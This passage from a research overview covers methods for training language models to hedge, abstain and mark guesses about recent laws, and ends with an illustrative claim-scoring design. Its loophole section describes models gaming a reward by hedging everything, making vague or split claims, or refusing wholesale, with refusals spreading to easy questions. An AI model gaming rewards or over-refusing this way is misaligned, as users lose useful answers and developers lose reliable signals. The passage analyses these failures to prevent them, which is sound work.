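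4. Choose a hedge from a fixed scale, such as "possible" for 40 to 55 per cent and "very likely" for 80 to 90 per cent.
5. Rewrite the answer with the hedges included.

The researchers did this for ten answers to each of 5,654 trivia questions, then trained the model on the rewritten answers. The table shows how well OLMo 2 13B's wording matched its confidence, as measured by cMFG, which gives equal weight to each level of confidence.

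| Questions | Original model | Asked to express uncertainty | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points. The model had trained only on PopQA, so the improvement carried over to other trivia. But hedging every claim equally can score almost as high on this measure, so the scores alone are weak evidence that the model hedges the right claims.

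The scale works poorly when the model lacks information. The method labels a claim "impossible" if fewer than about one in ten of the model's answers agree with it. On PopQA, 54 per cent of the trained model's answers contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". The baker could read in such a summary that it is almost impossible that the allergen rule took effect in July, when the model only lacks the date. It would be better for the summary to state that the model lacks the date, or to leave the date out.

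*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model trained with Eikema and colleagues' method still worded its low-confidence answers badly, and that a newer method largely corrected this. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven models and found that training models to reason at length did not by itself make their wording match their confidence more faithfully.

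At least 98 per cent of the answers in Eikema and colleagues' experiment made a single claim, and the researchers say they have not tested summaries with several claims. Their method also teaches a model to present an outdated rule as certain if the model gives that rule every time it is asked.

### Teaching the new facts directly

A developer could instead write correct summaries of recent laws and train the model to imitate them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found a serious drawback. They sorted facts by whether a Google model could already give them when asked in several ways, then trained the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

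The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. As it learned them, it began to make mistakes about other facts it had known. When it trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on facts it had originally known well fell from 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage, but a developer who does either also gives up most of the new knowledge.

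Later work suggests that this trade-off is avoidable. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in a small Qwen model, whose accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 percentage points. When they added a penalty for moving too far from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, the drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without it.

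The researchers traced most of the forgetting to overlap between new and old names. Learning that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece led the model to make errors about real cities such as Milan. When random codes replaced the names, the model forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. An amendment usually shares its name and much of its wording with the law it changes, so similar interference seems likely with policy facts, though the experiment didn't include any.

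Even if a model is trained safely on last month's laws, its training data won't include laws passed afterward, so it still needs to learn to mark what that data doesn't cover.

### Whether a claim could be known by a certain date

A claim that starts as a guess can later become documented. Before the Council's decision on 29 June 2026, an assistant could have reported that adoption of the Digital Omnibus amendment was expected, but not that it had happened.

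In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) train models to make this distinction with a method called temporal critique fine-tuning. Given a question, a cutoff date and a proposed answer, the model learns to explain whether the answer uses information from after that date, and then to give a verdict. GPT-5.4 wrote the training critiques. Its instructions for critiquing longer answers allowed statements that an event was scheduled, announced or expected, if people knew this by the cutoff, but not statements that a later event had already happened.

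After the training, the models answered questions without writing a critique first. The questions came from *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can ignore what they know about later events. One task is to give the exact date of an unexpected event, such as a shipwreck, from a point in time before it happened. Another is to give facts about a topic using only what was known by a cutoff date. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

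| Training | Gave the date of a future event | Facts from after the cutoff | Facts supported by earlier sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 21.8% | 61.7% |
| Imitating acceptable answers | 35.5% | 20.8% | 62.2% |
| Critiques | 0.8% | 14.0% | 66.2% |

The first column may make the method look better than it is. The right answer to every question in that task is "I don't know", so a model that refused everything would get the best possible score, zero. The other columns are more persuasive, because the model used fewer later facts and gave more facts with earlier support. When the critiques checked whether claims were true but ignored the date, the share of later facts was 22.0 per cent, about the same as with no training.

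These models had information about later events and had to leave it out. A model summarizing events near its training cutoff lacks information about what happened later and may invent it. Learning to distinguish "expected to adopt" from "adopted" could help with both problems, but Ding and colleagues didn't test this, and they list law among the subjects they left unexplored.

### When the documents don't give an answer

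A document about the right law may not state the date a user wants. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a similar problem. Each question was about a particular period and came with a document that sometimes didn't contain the answer. Correctly replying "No Answer" earned 1 point, and a correct answer earned up to 2. Answering an unanswerable question or refusing an answerable one earned nothing.

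With this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave exactly the right answer to 43 per cent of the easier questions and 36 per cent of the harder ones, compared with 40 and 30 per cent for GPT-4o. It also abstained correctly more often than GPT-4o on the easier set, but on the harder set it answered many more of the questions that had no answer.

How often the model abstained depended heavily on the share of unanswerable questions in the training data. At 12.4 per cent it rarely abstained, and at 50 per cent it abstained every time. The rewards help explain both results. If a model can't tell which questions have answers, always abstaining would earn it an average of only 0.12 points at the lower share and 0.5 at the higher. At the higher share, always answering would earn more only if its answers to the answerable questions averaged more than 1 point.

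The ability to abstain also didn't carry over to other kinds of questions. On the SQuAD reading test, the original model correctly abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, but it also refused to answer more than a thousand answerable ones. After training on the easier time-related questions, it correctly abstained on 11. A developer who trains a model to abstain on one kind of policy question would therefore need to test it on others.

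### Learning to search by date

Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, trained LegalSearch-R1, a model with seven billion parameters, to look up Chinese law. It could search the web or a collection of 16 statutes that recorded when each version of every article was in force. The reward depended on the format and final answer, with nothing extra for including dates in searches, but the model learned to include them. On the main test it made 502 searches with a date, while other search agents made between 97 and 227.

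For example, in an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, the model found through a web search that the rules on notarized wills had changed in 2021. It then retrieved the earlier law, under which an audio recording could not override a notarized will. Systems that applied the current code reached the opposite conclusion.

LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.7 out of 100 for reproducing the correct version of an article of law, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model answering from memory, scored 63.3. On the other six tasks, their averages were almost equal, at 49.1 and 48.4. Most of LegalSearch-R1's advantage on the test therefore came from the task that a dated collection of statutes helps with most. The collection contains no court rulings, and the training reward does not depend on whether the answer marks its inferences.

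### An illustrative scoring design

Developers could combine these methods to train a model to mark its guesses about recent policy. The design here is illustrative, and none of the studies tested it. It takes the Digital Omnibus as its example and assumes a model without web search whose effective cutoff is 20 June 2026, after the European Parliament's vote and before the Council's.

The developer decides in advance which four facts a summary should contain. A grader splits the model's summary into claims and checks each one against official documents. A claim is supported if the latest official document on that point, as of the effective cutoff, states it. Each claim gets two scores:

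- For support, it gets 1 point if it is supported and 0 if it isn't.
- For marking, it gets 0 points if the wording fits, −1 if the model calls a supported claim a guess, and −3 if the model presents an unsupported claim as documented.

| Claim in the summary | Support | Marking, if the last claim is plain | Marking, if the last claim is a marked guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
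| The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The approved text moves the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The amendment took effect in July 2026 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The summary scores 0 (3 − 3) if it leaves the guess unmarked, and 3 if it says "probably took effect in July 2026, but this is a guess".

The guess is correct, since the amendment took effect on 27 July. A grader that checked only accuracy against today's documents would therefore give both versions full marks, and CURE's reward would give each 1.6 points. The illustrative design penalizes the unmarked version because no official document available to the model by 20 June could have given the date.

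If $s$ is the chance that a document supports a claim, stating the claim plainly earns $s - 3(1-s)$ on average. Marking it as a guess earns 0 either way, so stating it plainly is better only when $s$ is above 0.75. This works like a confidence target, except that the threshold applies to the chance that a document supports the claim rather than the chance that the claim is true.

### Testing the design for loopholes

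A model could try to avoid penalties by marking everything as an inference. In the example, this would score 0, three points less than marking only the guess. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, has another safeguard. It reduces the reward when a description contains more uncertain phrases than the limit for its length.

Either safeguard could still fail in training. If most of the practice events are too recent for the model to know, marking every claim will score better than the model's usual answers, and the model could start doing the same for familiar events. Che and colleagues saw refusals spread from hard questions to easy ones in this way. Adding well-documented events should help, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the right mix will be hard to find.

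A model could also try to collect points by making vague claims. "The amendment changes several deadlines" is true and supported, but it doesn't tell a company when to comply. Under the list of four facts, a vague sentence earns a point only if it gives one of the required facts. Otherwise, a model could earn a point for each such sentence, or split one fact into several claims. CURE addresses the same problem by checking claims for relevance and verifiability and applying a fixed deduction for each claim.

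The grader may also have a knowledge cutoff, so it could reject the Parliament's vote as invented if it relies on its training data. It needs the official documents, their publication dates, and a warning that its record of amendments may be incomplete. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the true date when it graded answers about single events. For longer answers, they instructed it to judge what people could reasonably have known, which made the grading depend more on its training data.

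The model's effective cutoff is harder to specify, because its knowledge fades over months. A document published before 20 June may never have reached the model, and a lucky guess about the Parliament's vote would then earn a full point. Comparing repeated answers would help detect such guesses, because a model that keeps changing the date is probably guessing.

A model could also refuse to summarize anything. For the Digital Omnibus, a refusal would score 0, the same as the summary with the unmarked guess. The test therefore also needs well-known events from long before the cutoff, such as the adoption of the original AI Act in 2024. A summary of that event with four supported claims would earn 4 points, and the developer could count refusals separately. Liu, Wei and colleagues first check that a model can recall an event before they test whether the model ignores it. The developer could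 use the same check to identify unnecessary refusals.

The design doesn't reward useful guesses. A marked guess scores the same as leaving the claim out, so training doesn't encourage the model to tell a company that the amendment probably took effect in July. A small bonus for guesses that help answer the question would fix this, but the model might then learn to add guesses just to raise its score.

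Researchers have tried most of the components separately, on other kinds of questions. The least tested component is the penalty for an unmarked guess that turns out to be true.

| Component | Closest test | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| A separate score for each claim | Liu and Wang, on general factual answers and biographies | Summaries of recent laws |
| Hedges matched to confidence | Eikema and colleagues, on trivia | Summaries with several claims |
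| Judging what was known by a date | Ding and colleagues, on past events and Wikipedia topics | Law, and events near the model's own cutoff |
| Finding the version in force | Fan and colleagues, on Chinese statutes | Court rulings and other legal systems |
| A penalty for unmarked guesses that prove correct | None of these studies | Whether a model can learn from it without marking everything |
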